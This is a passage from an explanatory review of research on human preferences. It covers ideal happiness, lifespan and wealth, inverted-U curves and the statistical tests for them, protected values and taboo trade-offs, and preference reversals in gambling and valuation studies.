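The way the questions were asked may partly explain why people chose such modest levels. An IQ of 130 is higher than that of about 98% of people, and participants may have chosen it partly because it was one of five scores labelled on a diagram they saw. On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who wants to be able to grieve for a friend would avoid that answer, however happy they would otherwise like to be. Perfect health didn't require a similar sacrifice, which may be part of the reason more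 people chose it.

People were also more divided than the median lifespan suggests. With the pill, 29.3% of people in the first survey wanted to live forever and at least half wanted to live 120 years or less, so at most about a fifth wanted a longer but finite life.

Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that ideals would be lower in cultures shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They call these cultures holistic and say they put more emphasis on balance between opposites. On the five scales, people in holistic cultures averaged 74, against 80 elsewhere, in the first survey, and 72 against 78 in the second. Their median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 years, against 150 elsewhere. The gap probably does not come from a habit of avoiding the ends of scales, because it also appeared in the lifespans that people wrote in and did not appear when people rated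 an ideal society on similar scales.

But the difference is small compared with the variation within each group, and other research ranks countries differently. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, describe a study of about 13,000 people in 49 countries, in which only about 15% put ideal happiness at the maximum. Ideals were highest in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. In that study, 86% of Germans put the ideal at "very happy" or above, compared with at most 30% of Japanese. Yet on Hornsey and colleagues' scales, Germans averaged 72 and Japanese 71.

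The two studies measured different things. Krys and colleagues measured only life satisfaction, and they asked how an "ideal or perfect person" would rate their life, not how happy the respondents themselves wanted to be. Most people choose less than the maximum on either question, but how cultures rank seems to depend on which question researchers ask.

### How much money is enough?

Economics textbooks often assume that people's wants for goods and services are unlimited. To test this, Bain and Bongiorno asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose one of eight hypothetical lotteries (*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, 2022). The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the top prize would have made its winner the world's richest person. Bain explains that every lottery had the same chance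 of winning, so choosing a smaller prize did not improve anyone's odds (*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, 2022). Using a lottery also kept people from thinking about the long hours, risks or crimes that great wealth might require.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8% to 39%. In the United States, by contrast, most people wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

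The answers had two peaks. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that many people chose amounts from $1 million to $10 million, only a few chose $1 billion, and more chose $100 billion. As with lifespans, some people seem to want a particular amount while others want the most on offer, so an average of the two groups would describe hardly anyone.

Choosing $10 million over $100 billion at the same odds is strange if taken literally. The winner of the larger prize could keep $10 million and give the rest away, so the larger prize can hardly be worse unless great wealth is a burden even to someone who gives it up. More likely, people named the amount they thought would be enough. In that case, their answers are evidence that preferences level off at satiation rather than decline after a peak.

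The choices were also hypothetical. In Holt and Laury's gambling experiments, raising the stakes clearly changed people's choices only when the money was real. Someone who turns down an imaginary $100 billion might well accept the real money. Few people can have much idea how life with $1 billion differs from life with $10 million. Some people may also have answered in ways that made them look good. Bain found that people who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others, but they ranked helping others no higher among their values than other people did. Some people may have chosen a small prize to avoid seeming greedy.

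### Do new wants replace old ones?

Many economists would accept that any particular want can be satisfied but argue that another always takes its place, because aspirations rise. In *Income and Happiness* (2001), the economist Richard Easterlin argued that people's aspirations grow along with their income over their lives, but that people assume their aspirations will stay the same when they imagine their future. If he is right, people's answers to a question about an ideal life reflect only the wants they have now.

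Easterlin's evidence came from a large US survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. It asked people which of ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home and travel, they wanted and which they had. According to Bain's summary in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, people went on wanting about two more goods than they had, even as their incomes rose.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed this survey and reached a different conclusion. They included all 11,865 participants. They say Easterlin's work used selected groups and, in some analyses, education in place of income. About a third of participants had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

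The list makes that result hard to interpret. Someone who owns all ten goods has no unfulfilled wants on the list, even if they also want a yacht. Richer people are more likely to own all ten, so the list alone could make wants seem to shrink as income rises. Bain answers that economists accepted the same list when it supported the claim that wants are insatiable. That is a fair reply to Easterlin, but it doesn't tell us what people want beyond the ten goods. Comparing richer people with poorer ones also cannot show how one person's wants change as they get richer.

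Two broader questions in the survey avoid the problem with the list. Only about half of the participants said they wanted a lot of money, and only about half wanted a job that paid much more than average. These answers are better evidence that not everyone wants great wealth, although someone who doesn't aim for wealth might still welcome a raise. The millionaires described earlier were similarly divided over whether more wealth would make them happier.

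The two sides may be closer than they seem. According to Bain, an economics journal editor who rejected the reanalysis wrote that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". A weaker claim, that standards tend to rise with income, has wide support. O'Connor's *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026) lists it among the main explanations for why countries with faster long-run growth do not seem to gain more happiness. New wants may also be worth having. Berggren's *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* argues that people who keep raising their standards may lead better but less happy lives.

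### How a good thing becomes too much

In 1977 Clyde Coombs and George Avrunin argued that single-peaked preferences, those with a best amount, are common because good things satiate and bad things escalate. If the benefits of something grow more and more slowly while its drawbacks grow faster and faster, the difference between them can have only one peak.

Suppose x cups of coffee a day bring a benefit of 12 ln(1 + x), and the harm from jitters and lost sleep is x².

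| Cups a day | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 4 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 25 | −3.5 |

The peak is at two cups, where one more sip adds as much harm as benefit. The benefit alone has no peak. Someone who drank at most one cup a day would have little reason to suspect that five would be worse than none.

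In a 2011 review, the psychologists Adam Grant and Barry Schwartz argued that this pattern, an inverted U, is widespread. In their view, traits and experiences that psychologists treat as simply good, such as optimism and generosity, have costs that outweigh the benefits at high enough levels. For example, among Australians in their sixties, well-being was higher for people who volunteered a moderate amount than for those who volunteered a great deal or not at all.

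### Why a fitted curve can invent a peak

Much of the evidence for inverted Us comes from a statistical method that finds them too easily. Researchers usually fit a quadratic curve,

y = ax + bx²

plus a constant, and report a peak if b is negative and statistically significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, points out that this procedure can mistake a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising, for an inverted U.

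For example, suppose that incomes are spread evenly from just above zero to $200,000 and that value is exactly the logarithm of income. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at $160,000. From there to $200,000, the quadratic falls by 0.20, while the true curve rises by 0.22. A larger sample would not help, because the error comes from the formula, not chance. A quadratic with a negative b has to turn down somewhere, so it cannot represent a curve that rises steeply and then levels off.

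Simonsohn's alternative, published in full as *Two Lines* (2018), splits the data at some value of x and fits a separate straight line to each part. The data count as an inverted U only if the left line rises and the right line falls, both significantly. The lines don't have to match the true curve, since each only estimates the average slope over its range. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure chooses the split to increase statistical power for the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, which makes a real peak easier to detect.

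The two lines must also be allowed not to meet. If researchers force them to meet, the estimated slope on one side affects the other, and false peaks become common. This matters for the earlier dispute about happiness above $200,000, where a model with a jump showed a plateau and a model with a kink did not. By Simonsohn's reasoning, the jump model gives a better estimate of the average slope above the threshold, although neither model makes up for the shortage of rich participants.

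A recent study of AI and creativity shows how much the result can depend on the statistical method. In the study, 188 workers rated how much they used AI, and their supervisors rated how creative the workers were. A quadratic curve suggested that moderate users were the most creative. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data with two lines and found no significant inverted U (p = .81). About 38% of the workers were between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% were between 6 and 7. The quadratic curve bent down among the few heavy users because it had fitted a steep rise among the many light ones. When Simonsohn left out the lightest users, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data.

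The two-lines test has limits too. Its first version gave false positives about 20% of the time in an example where the data were noisier on one side of the split. Simonsohn fixed this by changing how the test calculates margins of error. The test does not show where the peak is, and it can miss a real peak if few people are beyond it, so failing to detect a peak doesn't show that more is always better.

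### Free time and jam

In 2021 Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield combined surveys and experiments to study free time. In a time-use survey of 21,736 Americans, well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and declined after about five. In another survey of 13,639 workers, well-being levelled off without a clear decline. People with many free hours may also be ill or lonely, so the decline in the first survey could have other causes. Experiments can provide better evidence of a peak, because researchers decide who gets how much.

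In the experiments, the researchers asked people to imagine having a certain amount of free time every day for at least six months. People expected to be less happy with seven hours than with three and a half, mainly because they would feel unproductive. They also expected to be less happy with only 15 minutes, because they would feel stressed. Random assignment rules out differences between the groups as an explanation, but people were still only predicting how they would feel. People can be bad at predicting the effects of a disability, as the section on adaptation described, and they may be no better at predicting the effects of leisure.

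Experiments have given mixed results on whether people can have too much choice, which was once a favourite example of too much of a good thing. In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. When Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was almost zero.

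Results varied widely around that average. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found that adding options was more likely to cause trouble when the options were hard to compare or people did not know what they wanted. Too much choice is probably a real problem in some situations, but the jam study made it seem far more general than it is.

### What makes a peak

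Preference for a good can peak because people have had enough of the good itself, because it has side effects, or because it crowds out something else. Any of these can produce the same curve, but how the curve shifts when circumstances change depends on the cause.

Satiation alone usually flattens the preference curve. The curve peaks only if more of the good becomes unpleasant in itself, as with sweetness or loud music, or if having more has some small drawback.

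When a peak comes from side effects, as in the coffee example, removing the harm removes the peak. The income turning points described earlier may be of this kind if the drop comes from the long hours that go with high pay. Krys and colleagues looked for side effects of wanting maximum happiness and found that countries with higher happiness ideals also had more alcohol use. This evidence is weak because it compares countries, not people, and the link faded when they allowed for how "WEIRD" the countries were.

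Crowding out happens when goods compete for time, money or attention. Suppose a person has 16 waking hours and spends f of them on leisure, and the value of the day is

ln f + 3 ln(16 − f)

The best amount of leisure is four hours, even though every extra hour is good in itself. With 20 waking hours, the best amount would be five, so it depends on how much time a person has and what else they could do with it. Meaning may compete with happiness in a similar way. Krys and colleagues cite a study in which people in the happiest societies reported less meaning in life than people in moderately happy ones, though this study also compares countries.

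Changing the circumstances and seeing whether the peak moves can help identify its cause. In a further experiment, Sharif and colleagues asked people to imagine spending their free time either productively or unproductively. Seven hours seemed worse than three and a half only when the time was spent unproductively. This suggests that the problem was feeling useless, not having too much free time as such.

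Hornsey and colleagues' two questions about lifespan allow a similar comparison, since the pill removes the frailty that comes with a very long life. With the pill, the median answer rose only from 90 to 120 years, so frailty seems to explain only part of why most people want a limited life. The survey did not ask for their other reasons, which might include not wanting to outlive their friends or feeling that 120 years would be enough.

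## Are there thresholds at which people stop trading one good for another?

The curves in the previous sections all allow for trade, so someone who loses a little of one good can be just as well off with enough of another. But some people say that nothing could make up for certain losses. Such a preference is called lexical, after the way words are ordered in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A milder version gives one good absolute priority only up to a threshold, such as enough water to drink.

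Suppose a household needs 5 litres of water a day for drinking, and a neighbour offers to buy one litre of its supply. The table shows the lowest price the household would accept under four different preferences.

| Preference | Has 10 litres | Has 6 litres | Has 5 litres | Has 3 litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve | $1.05 | $1.82 | $2.23 | $4.05 |
| Kink at 5 litres | $1 | $1 | $4 | $4 |
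| Jump at 5 litres | $1 | $1 | $21 | $1 |
| Lexical below 5 litres | $1 | $1 | No price | No price |

On the steep curve, w litres are worth 10 ln w dollars, so the price of a litre rises smoothly as w falls. With a kink, each litre is suddenly worth more below the threshold. With a jump, only the litre that takes the household below 5 is unusually valuable. To tell these patterns apart, researchers need large enough offers on both sides of the threshold. If the neighbour never offered more than $20, a household with 5 litres would refuse every time whether its preference had a jump or was lexical. Refused offers cannot prove that a preference is lexical, because the household might have accepted a higher one.

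Offers that involve risk allow a sharper test. A household that wants $21 for the critical litre should accept about 21 cents for a 1% chance of losing it, while one with a lexical preference should refuse any sum, however small the chance.

### Do basic needs come first?

In 1943 the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that human needs form a hierarchy, in which people attend to hunger and danger before friendship and respect. If the hierarchy were lexical, friendship would do nothing for the well-being of a hungry person.

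Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested Maslow's theory of needs in 2011 with Gallup surveys of about 61,000 people in 123 countries. They found that meeting each need was associated with higher well-being, largely regardless of whether a person's other needs were met. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", because fulfilling the needs he listed is linked to happiness around the world, but that people can have good relationships and fulfil their potential even when their needs for food and safety aren't fully met. People may still tend to secure food first, but that does not show that meeting other needs has no value to them until they have it.

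Whether one need can offset another depends on the measure of well-being. In Tay and Diener's data, life evaluation was most closely linked to basic needs, and positive feelings to social life and respect. Good friends might therefore bring a hungry person's mood up to average but leave their life evaluation well below it. The surveys compared different people's well-being and did not ask anyone to choose between needs, so equal scores for two people would not show that either would swap a meal for a friendship.

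Needs may also help explain diminishing returns to money. Martela (2022) describes the proposal that money improves well-being only as far as it helps people meet their needs. On that view, each household might have a fairly sharp threshold, such as the income at which it can pay the rent. Because these thresholds differ, the average across thousands of households would still be a smooth curve. The smooth curves in income surveys therefore don't rule out thresholds for individual households.

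### Values that people say they would never trade

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade off, especially for money. In *Protected Values* (1997), they proposed that these values are rules about actions, not rankings of outcomes. For example, someone may think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

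If they are right, many protected values are not lexical preferences in the sense used here. A person who gave forests absolute priority over everything else would cut down one forest to save ten. People with protected values are less willing than others to make such trades. They object to the act of destroying a forest, so we can infer little from their refusal about how much they value forests compared with other goods.

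Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firm the refusals are. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made with child labour. In 57% of their answers, students said the action was unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify it. They could often think of one, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals. In a later online experiment with 63 people, participants withdrew 17 of 51 refusals after the same request.

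Lowering the risk had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people imagined they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out wild species. Some said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved it 43% of the time, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. To test whether people simply treat tiny risks as zero, Baron and Leshner ran a further experiment that also varied the amount of harm. Both the amount and the probability affected people's answers, whether or not they held a protected value.

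Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". This description overstates the results of the first test, in which most refusals survived a direct request to reconsider. The evidence from small risks counts more against absolute priority, but it does not show that every refusal has a price. Suppose that losing a species has a value of −10 for someone, and that no amount of money is worth more than +4 to them. They would sincerely refuse any sum for the certain loss of the species. But they would accept a 30% chance of losing it for enough money, because the expected loss is only 3. Someone can therefore sincerely say "no amount of money" without having a lexical preference, if the value they place on money has a ceiling.

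True infinite values would make it hard to add up what people want. If one person in a survey places an infinite value on a forest, the average is infinite, no matter what everyone else answers. If another person places an infinite value on something that conflicts with the forest, the calculation gives no answer.

### Offers that make things worse

People offered money for something sacred may take offence as well as refuse. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a five-year-old boy with a $1 million liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. On a seven-point scale of outrage, he scored 1.5 if he chose quickly to save the boy and 3.4 if he made the same choice after long thought. When the choice was between two sick children, people instead thought better of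 him for taking his time.

People who answer survey questions about the price of a life are in a similar position to the administrator. Even considering a price may look bad, which gives them a reason to refuse that is unrelated to how they would choose in private. But the refusals do not seem to be just for show. Lim and Baron studied protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found that posturing did not appear to explain them.

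Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone describes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, note that most of the research involves low stakes. They expect people to give way as the stakes rise, because nobody has enough resources to support every sacred cause without limit.

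The best evidence against that prediction comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the right of return. Some people saw the deal alone, while others saw it with an added material benefit, such as $1 billion a year for ten years.

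The added benefit reduced opposition among people who disliked the concession but did not rule it out. Among absolutists, who said that no benefit could justify it, the offer increased both anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side reduced both. When the deal included a gesture such as Israel recognizing the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizing for past wrongs, the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger fell by about half.

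A lexical preference cannot explain these results. Someone with absolute priorities should still prefer the deal with the money, because the two deals are otherwise the same. More likely, the money made the deal seem like a sale rather than a compromise. The study measured anger and support for violence, not whether people would have accepted a real agreement, so it can't show that no amount of money would have persuaded them. It does show that raising an offer can move people further from accepting it, which none of the four preferences in the table allows.

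### How much more do bad things weigh?

People also tend to give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. In a 2001 review, Roy Baumeister and colleagues found this pattern in areas ranging from close relationships to first impressions. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates of loss aversion and found that people weigh losses roughly twice as heavily as equal gains when making choices. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues reported in 2018 that well-being was more than twice as sensitive to economic contractions as to growth.

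The size of the asymmetry is disputed. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not generally outweigh gains and that researchers had neglected contrary results, especially for small amounts. Diminishing returns also produce some asymmetry, but Rabin's theorem implies that over small amounts it is far too little to explain a factor of two.

Even if losses weigh twice as much as gains, a large enough gain can still make up for a loss, so this is a kink rather than a threshold. Where the kink occurs also depends on what people count as a loss. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that some people who would not give up a protected value for a gain would do so to prevent a loss. Since the same result can often be described as a gain or as a prevented loss, a refusal may depend on which description the researcher chose.

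### The worst states

A few studies ask people to trade severe suffering against time. Health economists use them to score states of health on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. In a British survey from the 1990s, people considered states described by a standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D. If someone thought a state was worse than death, the interviewer looked for the point at which they were indifferent between dying at once and spending t years in that state followed by 10 − t years in full health. If v is the value of a year in the state, then

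tv + (10 − t) = 0

so v = −(10 − t)/t. Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives the state a value of −1. The shortest period in the survey was three months, so the lowest possible value was −39. At that value, a month in the state cancels out 39 months of full health.

To keep a few extreme answers from dominating the average, researchers rescaled the negative values to −(10 − t)/10, which turned −39 into −0.975. In the published scores, the worst state, which combines confinement to bed with extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, has a value of −0.594. In 2018 Nancy Devlin and colleagues published values for England based on a newer version of the questionnaire and a different interview method, whose lowest possible score was −1. The worst state scored −0.285, and only about 5% of states were worse than death, compared with about a third before. The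 descriptions and participants had also changed, so the interview method can't explain the whole difference.

These scores are poor evidence about whether suffering has a lexical threshold. Someone who would refuse even a minute in the worst state, whatever followed, could not score lower than someone who would refuse three months. The formula also assumes that every month in a state is equally bad, although some people can bear a state for a while but not for long. Most respondents had never been in the states they were judging.

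Evidence from real pain is limited because researchers can't ethically inflict severe suffering. In a 2009 experiment by Ivo Vlaev and colleagues, people used real money to avoid moderately painful electric shocks. They were willing to trade, but how much they paid depended heavily on how much cash they had just received and how strong the other recent shocks had been. In a 2021 survey by Mark Burish and colleagues, people with cluster headaches, one of the most painful known conditions, rated the pain 9.7 out of 10 on average. This is another ceiling effect, so the scores can hardly show whether some attacks are several times worse than others.

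There is even less evidence on how much pleasure could make up for severe suffering. In 2022 Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that people gave suffering more weight than happiness when judging imaginary populations. But the participants were judging other people's lives, and were probably comfortable at the time. No study has observed a representative group of people trading extreme suffering against extreme pleasure, so answers to whether enough pleasure could ever compensate for the worst states rest almost entirely on argument.

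### Thresholds created by the method

Some thresholds appear only because researchers have divided a continuous quantity in two. Suppose that people's access to food is spread evenly from 1 to 10, and well-being is its natural logarithm. If a survey counts everyone below 3 as having an unmet need, average well-being is 0.65 in that group and 1.82 among everyone else. It looks as if crossing the threshold brings a large benefit, even though people at 2.9 and 3.1 are almost equally well off. The same problem arises with surveys that ask only whether people had enough money for food. The results of the kink and jump models of income similarly depended on how researchers fit the curve.

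The way a question is asked can also reverse a result. People with protected values often seem not to care about quantity: they judge destroying a small forest to be as bad as destroying a large one. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (2007), Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin compared two ways of asking. One confirmed the earlier finding, but with the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than people without them. Ignoring quantity isn't unique to protected values. In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) notes that people often judge how important a kind of good is without considering how much of it is at stake.

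A model can hide a real refusal just as easily. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, asked 651 people to choose between organ-transplant policies that differed in cost and in lives saved. Their model gives each policy a score, V, in which βₖ is the weight of feature xₖ:

V = Σ βₖxₖ + τI

Here I is 1 if a policy saves money at the expense of lives compared with an alternative, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ is negative for people who dislike such trade-offs and is the same however many lives are at stake. This makes it a jump, like the third row of the water table. Because τ must be finite, the model implies that a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty, even for someone who would never accept the trade.

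Some participants first read a text urging them to answer as if the costs were real. The text reduced what they would pay to save lives but, on average, not what they would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off. Among participants who had not read the text, religious people would pay more than others to avoid a taboo trade-off. This difference disappeared among those who had read it. So the aversion to taboo trade-offs seems to be partly a stable preference and partly a result of the situation being imaginary.

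Nobody has counted how many claimed thresholds are artefacts. In Baron and Leshner's experiments, people abandoned between a tenth and a third of their absolute refusals when they tried to think of exceptions, and about half when the risk was small enough. The samples were small and mostly students, and the choices had no real consequences. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that describing the same outcomes differently did not change the choices of people with strong protected values, although it clearly affected people with few.

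## Why do preferences reverse when the question changes?

Some of the curves in earlier sections come from people's choices, some from the prices they name and some from their ratings. If these all measure the same preference, they should at least rank the same options in the same order, but often they don't. A preference reversal occurs when a person's preference between two options changes only because researchers ask about it differently.

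### A safer bet and a long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it than for the riskier one.

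The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they put a higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Most students never made the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet. Students rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs they reversed as in the others, so indifference does not explain the result.

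Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. The $4 prize needs almost no adjustment, but the $16 prize needs a large one. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payoff and the safer bets 7 cents below. One student in a later experiment defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

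Reversals can lose people money. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who chose a safer bet over a long shot three times in a row, but finally priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, give him the safer bet in exchange for it, and buy the safer bet back for 400. The trader would then have both bets back, along with 150 of the student's points, and could repeat the process. Economists call this a money pump. Of 11 participants interviewed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change.

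### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that these results had much to do with real economic behaviour. Students might have been careless with imaginary money, for example, or inflated their selling prices out of a habit of bargaining. Grether and Plott's paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

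Grether and Plott used real money and a pricing method that rewards honesty. The seller names a minimum price for a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least the minimum, the seller receives the full offer. Otherwise, the seller plays the bet. The minimum affects whether a sale happens but not the sale price, so exaggerating it gains the seller nothing and risks missing a good offer. People still reversed their preferences, and real money made reversals slightly more common, if anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino gamblers in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a replication in Las Vegas.

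In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell whether a reversal comes from overpricing a bet or from circular choices. In one example, a person chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $6. The researchers then offer a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. If the person takes the $5 over the long shot, they overpriced it at $6. If they prefer the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safer bet, their choices are circular, because they also chose the safer bet over the long shot.

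Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular. About two-thirds came purely from overpricing the long shot, and most of the rest combined that with underpricing the safer bet. People reversed in the same way when no risk was involved. Most would rather have $1,600 in a year and a half than $3,550 in ten years, but most also put a higher present value on the $3,550. In both cases, people seem to give the amount of money more weight when they have to answer in money.

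### How much of it is noise?

Mistakes alone can look like a reversal. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the long shot. If people make many mistakes when choosing, 45% might choose the safer bet. If they make fewer mistakes when pricing, only 10% might price the safer bet above the long shot. The two questions then give very different results, although nobody's preference has changed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Let p be the share of cases in which the person truly prefers the safer bet, and suppose that choices and prices each have a fixed error rate. The students' answers fell into four groups:

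| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | a = 8.5% | b = 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | c = 3.1% | d = 45.9% |

Under these assumptions, the error rates cancel out and

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits the data.

That test assumes everyone makes errors at the same rate, but people who are nearly indifferent probably make more mistakes than people with strong preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences across 323 earlier experiments, most of which had found the usual pattern of more caution in choices than in prices. Even under the paper's strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments clearly conflicted with stable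 preferences.

These tests are weak, however, because they use only the overall share of people giving each answer. In newer data where the same people made choices and named prices, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of the groups they analysed. This result depends on assuming that errors and preferences follow bell curves. People were usually more cautious in their choices than in their prices when they compared a sure amount with a bet that had two possible outcomes, but the reverse was true when the bet had three.

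Noise therefore explains many published reversals better than researchers used to think, but it does not fit the original experiment well. If the students' pricing errors were as likely to be too high as too low, they would cancel out in the average. The students would then have valued the long shots at more than twice their average payoff, and would be unlikely to choose the safer bets half the time, as they did, unless they were choosing almost at random.

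### When less is worth more

The bets differ in both risk and prize, so people have to weigh risk against prize. Reversals can also happen when one option is a larger amount of the same good. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students how much they would pay for servings of ice cream and for sets of dinnerware. Some judged one option alone, while others saw both side by side.

| Option | Price when judged alone | Price when judged side by side |
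|---|---|---|
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilling a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 24 dishes, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| The same 24, plus 7 intact and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |

Hsee proposed that people who judge an option alone rely on whatever is easy to evaluate, even if it matters less. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see whether a cup is full. He expected people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth, to be less likely to make the mistake.

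The main effect held up in a mostly successful replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). The study had 403 participants, according to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference abstract about the same work. The effect shrank from 0.74 standard deviations in the original study to 0.32 in the replication for ice cream, and from 0.97 to 0.76 for dinnerware. There was weaker evidence that people value the larger option more when they see both.

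Hsee considers side-by-side comparison better for finding out which option is objectively worth more, but points out that people usually experience one thing at a time. Someone eating from an overfilled cup is not thinking about a larger, half-empty one. Side-by-side comparison, also commonly used to collect human judgements for training AI systems, can therefore give weight to differences that people would never notice in use.

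### Paying to save birds

In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, a second read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope.

The problem resembles the one in the ice cream example, because each person saw only one number and few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of birds to lose. Respondents may have pictured a single bird covered in oil and based their answers on how upset the image made them. The answers therefore probably don't show how people value additional birds. If they did, the first 2,000 birds would be worth 4 cents each and the next 198,000 about four-thousandths of a cent each, which would be an extreme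 case of diminishing returns.

Critics also blamed the wording. The survey described the losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which makes them sound similar. Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that in most of them, people offered more for larger amounts. That weakens the claim that people ignore quantity altogether, but they may still respond to it far less than they would if they saw all the amounts together.

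### Choosing more pain

People can also neglect how long an experience lasts. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

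This matches the colonoscopy results described earlier. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people remember a painful episode mainly by its worst and final moments. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then eases steadily to 5 over the long trial's extra 30 seconds. The average of the worst and final moments is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 675 for the long one.

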